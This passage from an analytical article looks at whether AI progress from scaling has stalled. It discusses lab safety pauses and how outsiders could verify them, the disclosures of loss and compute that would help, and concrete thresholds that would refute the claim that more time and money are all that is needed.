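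The safeguards can also slow progress after training resumes. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute of the work it covers. With a fixed amount of compute, the company could do only about 83% as much of that work. To an outsider, this could look like a lower return on compute, even though the method would work as well as before.

#### Whether outsiders can believe a pause

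A company that has run out of money or botched a training run might prefer to call the delay a safety measure. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original November date and the new one, and that nobody outside the company will see when pretraining begins. New products still came out in the meantime, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November.

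Anthropic probably did delay the run. It disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus in October, and a false statement there could expose it to lawsuits. Tech Trenches accepts this. A shortage of money is an unlikely cause, because Anthropic held more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments even before its share sale. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. That expensive move fits a deliberate pause better than a lack of funds, but it doesn't rule out technical trouble with the planned model.

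Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes checking such claims through embedded evaluators. These are outside specialists with access similar to an employee's, like the banking supervisors who work inside some banks. An evaluator could confirm that chips were available and that an earlier run had met its forecast. By November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of improvised decisions.

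A lab's explanation for a delay is also easier to test if the lab announces dates in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their summer pauses after they had begun, when outsiders could only accept or doubt the explanation. Anthropic has now said that its next pretraining run will start in January. If the run has not started by spring, or the resulting model falls far below the old trend, a six-week safety delay will not be an adequate explanation.

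### The disclosures that would help most

A few figures would let outsiders test most of the explanations:

- The loss of every major model on a fixed test set, with dates. In OpenAI's November post, Pachocki asked the whole industry to be more open about this. thezvi called on Anthropic and Google by name and reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra hoped other companies would follow OpenAI. Microsoft published one result and Anthropic a whole curve.
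- The compute used for each large run and the loss the developer predicted beforehand. Gwern's test, whether results are worse than the known power laws predict, depends on both. Kaplan writes that loss can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, which suggests that Anthropic has some of the necessary information.
- Index scores for internal models, with the dates on which they finished training. METR obtained these for Anthropic, but no comparable investigation covers the other leading developers.
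- Success rates on the work that a company's own researchers give to its models. OpenAI and Google have published some. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, complains that Anthropic has not released data of the same detail and quality.
- The dates, scope and reasons of deliberate pauses, which an embedded evaluator could confirm.

The forecasts would add the most, because they are nearly always missing and are directly relevant to whether a method is exhausted. Loss figures are useful even if companies use different test data. thezvi argues that, for now, how loss changes within one family of models matters more than comparisons between companies. Tracking that change is also enough to look for a stall at a single developer.

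Kaplan's main concern is the use of loss as a limit on development. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. A developer close to a legal limit on loss would want its models to look worse at prediction than they are, while one trying to reassure investors would want them to look better. According to IT之家, Kaplan favours combining several measures, including capability benchmarks and outside audits. Observers looking for a stall also need several measures, because loss alone did not show the gains from reasoning models.

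Companies also have reasons to keep these figures private. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's losses gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting METR's report, in the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat. thezvi also expected a legal obstacle to delay Anthropic until at least 14 December, because a company that has just sold shares might be asked why a newly published figure was missing from its prospectus. Anthropic published its loss curve on 4 December, which suggests the obstacle was smaller than it looked.

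An outside evaluator can reduce the conflict between secrecy and verification. METR agreed that Anthropic could redact confidential information, but kept the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, but they know where they are relying on it.

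### What would refute "it only needs more time and money"

A person who believes in scaling can blame any flat period on a lack of money or, if money was plentiful, on a lack of time. If no result could count against the belief, the six explanations would be excuses. Predictions of a wall can have the same defect. Marcus had warned since 2022 that scaling might hit one, and in 2024 told Time, "I didn't know exactly when it would happen". An improved model can't disprove a warning that gives no date. Amodei has been more willing to treat the question as open. In remarks quoted in *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, he saw no sign of levelling off but said that progress "could stop at any time".

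The claim becomes testable if its supporters agree in advance on what would count against it. The thresholds below are judgements, but each is based on a rate or delay that researchers have estimated.

- **Missed forecasts by the end of 2029.** Two successive pretraining runs at a leading developer, each with about ten times the compute of the one before, train normally but reach losses that the developer's own formula would have predicted for less than a third of that compute. Training compute has grown 4.8-fold a year, so two tenfold increases would take about three years.
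- **A flat index through 2027 and 2028.** The leading developers' scores, including those of internal models, rise by less than 2 points a year. Their training compute at least doubles each year, and the best models still fail at least 30% of the tasks on the hardest tests.
- **A loss that stops falling by the end of 2029.** OpenAI's loss on its present test set is still above 0.70, although the company has kept increasing its training compute. Even at the slow rate that prevailed before 2026, it would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 by about August 2029.
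- **Costs that fall only as fast as chip prices through 2027 and 2028.** The cost of reaching a fixed score falls by less than 1.4-fold a year in both years, compared with Epoch AI's rough estimate of five- to tenfold. Better algorithms and data would then be contributing almost nothing.
- **No recovery after funding returns.** Developers lose funding and progress stops. Four years after spending starts growing again, new data centres are running at the planned scale, but the index is still rising by less than 2 points a year.

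Missed forecasts would count against pretraining but not against every other way of improving a model. The test needs two runs because an engineering failure could spoil one. Each developer should also record its forecast, with a range, before training starts. Otherwise it could choose a more favourable curve afterwards, since curves that fit the same early results can give very different forecasts for larger runs.

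A flat index would be the most damaging result, because the index covers reinforcement learning and longer reasoning as well as pretraining. Two years is long enough to detect one. With eleven releases and the same scatter of 3 points, the standard error of the measured rate is about 1.4 points a year. A measured rate of 2 points a year would then be hard to distinguish from zero, but nearly four standard errors below 7.5 points a year. If the index stayed flat while compute doubled every year, a lack of compute would no longer be a convincing explanation.

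The loss test is weaker on its own because nobody knows the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code. If it is just below 0.70, loss would stop falling because little was left to predict. Pachocki's expectation that smaller reductions will bring larger leaps near the floor could also be used to excuse stalled progress, so it needs a test too. If loss stays above 0.70 and the index also stops rising, the expected leaps have not come. If the index keeps rising, progress is continuing and the loss test can no longer measure it.

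Anyone can check how much it costs to reach a fixed score, even without the companies' help, as long as the test questions have not leaked into the training data. This measure would show whether developers had run out of more efficient methods, but not whether more compute could still produce gains.

The funding test would take longest, because money committed to a very large site may take two and a half to four years to produce revenue from a model trained there. Investors can get some evidence sooner by watching developers with large cash reserves, whose models should keep improving during the shortage if money is the problem. If those models also stop improving within a year or two, despite growing compute and benchmarks that still leave room for higher scores, the lack of money is probably not the main cause.

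None of these results had occurred by early December 2026. Loss was falling at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and index scores were still rising. The index and cost tests could be conclusive at the end of 2028, and the forecast and loss tests a year later.
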